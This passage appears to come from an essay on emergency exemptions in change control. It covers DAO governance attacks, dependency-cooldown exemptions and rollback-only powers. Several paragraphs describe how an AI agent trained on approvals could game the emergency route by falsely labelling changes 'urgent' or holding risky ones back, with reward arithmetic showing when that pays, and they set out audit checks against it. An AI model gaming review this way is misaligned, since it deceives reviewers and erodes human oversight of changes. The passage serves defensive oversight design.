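A later attacker did test whether anyone was paying attention, by submitting more than 20 pointless proposals over two months in 2023 to Synthetify, an organisation whose members had become inactive. Each stayed open for seven days, and only the attacker voted. The attacker then submitted a proposal with hidden code that took the organisation's money, and it passed unopposed. This is the clearest case in this field of a proposer measuring inattention before exploiting it. The seven-day wait was longer than most companies would tolerate, but it didn't prevent the theft because nobody was checking the proposals.

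A delay before changes take effect helps when people are watching. When an attacker tried to take over Indexed Finance, another such organisation, members already had a rival proposal under way that would have locked the money up forever, and it was due to take effect a day before the attacker's. The attacker settled for about $10,000. *SoK* attributes the escape partly to luck, but the members could benefit from that luck only because neither proposal took effect immediately.

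### Why the exemption attracts risky changes

Any company that imposes a waiting period on changes needs an emergency exemption, because some problems, such as a payments outage, can't be left until Monday. A proposer can use the exemption to avoid the wait by holding a risky change until a real emergency occurs, or by labelling an ordinary change as an emergency.

Tightening the ordinary route makes the emergency route more attractive. If flawed changes pass 30% of the time through the ordinary route and 50% of the time through the emergency route, a proposer gains 20 percentage points by using the emergency route. If the company adds a wait and a second reviewer, and the ordinary pass rate falls to 15%, the gain rises to 35 points.

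If ten of every 100 flawed changes are submitted as emergencies, about 18 or 19 of the 100 get past the reviewers. If the proposer learns to submit 60 as emergencies, 36 get past. The company would then be worse off than with a single ordinary review for every change, which would let 30 through.

People use easy exemptions freely, as Meta's developers did during the July freeze and Cloudflare's engineers did with the killswitch, with no sign of dishonesty in either case. An AI agent wouldn't need to be dishonest either, since training on approvals could teach it to write "urgent" because changes with that word pass more often.

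An agent that holds a change back will usually have finished it well before submitting it, so an auditor can check for this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of submission. To check for false emergency labels, the auditor can compare how often people and the agent mark changes as emergencies. If people mark 2% of 500 changes and the agent marks 6% of another 500, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent may get more of the repair work, so the auditor would still have to read some of its 30 emergency changes.

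### Exempting one change at a time

A narrow exemption requires more than the proposer's claim that there is an emergency. The shop could open the emergency route only when an alarm has gone off or someone other than the proposer has declared an incident. It could also limit the route to the part of the system that is failing, so that nobody can slip an unrelated change through during a payment outage.

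Dependabot's exemption for security updates is narrower than an "urgent" checkbox because it relies on published security advisories. An attacker could still exploit it by publishing a malicious version of a package and then reporting a security hole in the previous version. Tools might treat the malicious version as the fix and install it immediately.

AWS's two sample scripts both exempt packages with known vulnerabilities from the cooling-off period, but they differ in which version they install. The Python script installs the version that the advisory names as the fix. The JavaScript script installs the newest version, even if it is a malicious one published an hour earlier. AWS presents the scripts as demonstrations that need more work before real use.

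Santos-Grueiro studied how projects write exemptions to a different optional rule in pnpm, which refuses a version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for earlier versions. The rule blocks some legitimate releases, and 37% of the 4,516 projects that had turned it on had exempted something. Most named an exact version, but 290 projects exempted whole packages. A project that exempted all of axios to admit the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have admitted the attacker's 0.30.4.

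Another option is to shorten the wait without dropping the checks. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* suggests that companies in a hurry could pay a registry for a faster manual review, while the automatic scans still ran in full. Inside a company, this would mean calling in a second engineer during an outage instead of letting one approve alone. Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment on hurried testers supports this idea.

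### Powers that only undo

A company could restrict emergency powers to rollbacks, so that people can quickly reinstall an earlier version but have to wait before installing anything new. A proposer who faked an emergency would then gain little, because every available version would already have passed ordinary review. The company could also let an AI agent roll back changes overnight without letting it put new code into production.

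The power still needs limits. Rolling back can remove a security fix and reopen a hole that attackers know about, so the company should block rollbacks to versions with known holes. Turning something off isn't always safe either, as Cloudflare's killswitch outage showed. A quick rollback may also be impossible, as Microsoft's engineers found with a defect from months earlier. For cases like that, a company with a rollback-only rule would need another route that requires a second person's approval.

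No published trial compares rollback-only powers with broader ones. The argument rests on how they work, and it seems strong for faults that follow a recent change and weak for other faults.

### Expiry and next-day review

Emergency access tends to last longer than the emergency. Automatic expiry ends the access after, say, two hours unless someone other than the user renews it. That would suit the payment outage, where the urgent work finishes long before the engineer closes the incident.

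The evidence for making exemptions expire is indirect. pnpm keeps exemptions until someone deletes them, unless the project has turned on a setting that removes unused ones. Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that exempted the same security fix from 2023. An old exemption for an exact version does little harm, but one for a whole package also covers every later version. AWS's method is safer in this respect because it turns off the wait for one command only.

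Making the change itself expire is riskier. If the shop's fix went live on Saturday evening and was removed 24 hours later, payments could fail again on Sunday night. A better rule would keep the fix in place until Monday morning and require someone to review it then. The fix would be rolled back by default only if the earlier version still works.

Next-day review can change what an AI proposer learns, although it comes too late to prevent the damage a flaw does overnight. In the reward model from earlier, a flawed emergency change earns 0.50 on average if nobody finds the flaw afterwards. If a next-day review finds 70% of the flaws that got through, and the agent receives a penalty of 2 for each, the average falls to −0.20. The penalty also arrives within days, before the change could count as a success in a weekly round of training.

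This works only if the reviews take place and their results reach the training data. If staff carry out just 30% of the reviews, the average reward is 0.29, and the AI again benefits from using the emergency route. A fix that has worked all weekend is easy to approve on Monday without much scrutiny, so the company should assign the review to someone who didn't approve the fix on Saturday and let that person reject it without showing that it caused harm.

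Google's guide and ITIL's practices both call for emergency changes to be reviewed later, but there seem to be no published figures on how many organisations complete these reviews or what share of flaws the reviews catch. Companies could collect both numbers with little effort, since they already log emergency changes and could plant a few harmless flaws in those awaiting review.
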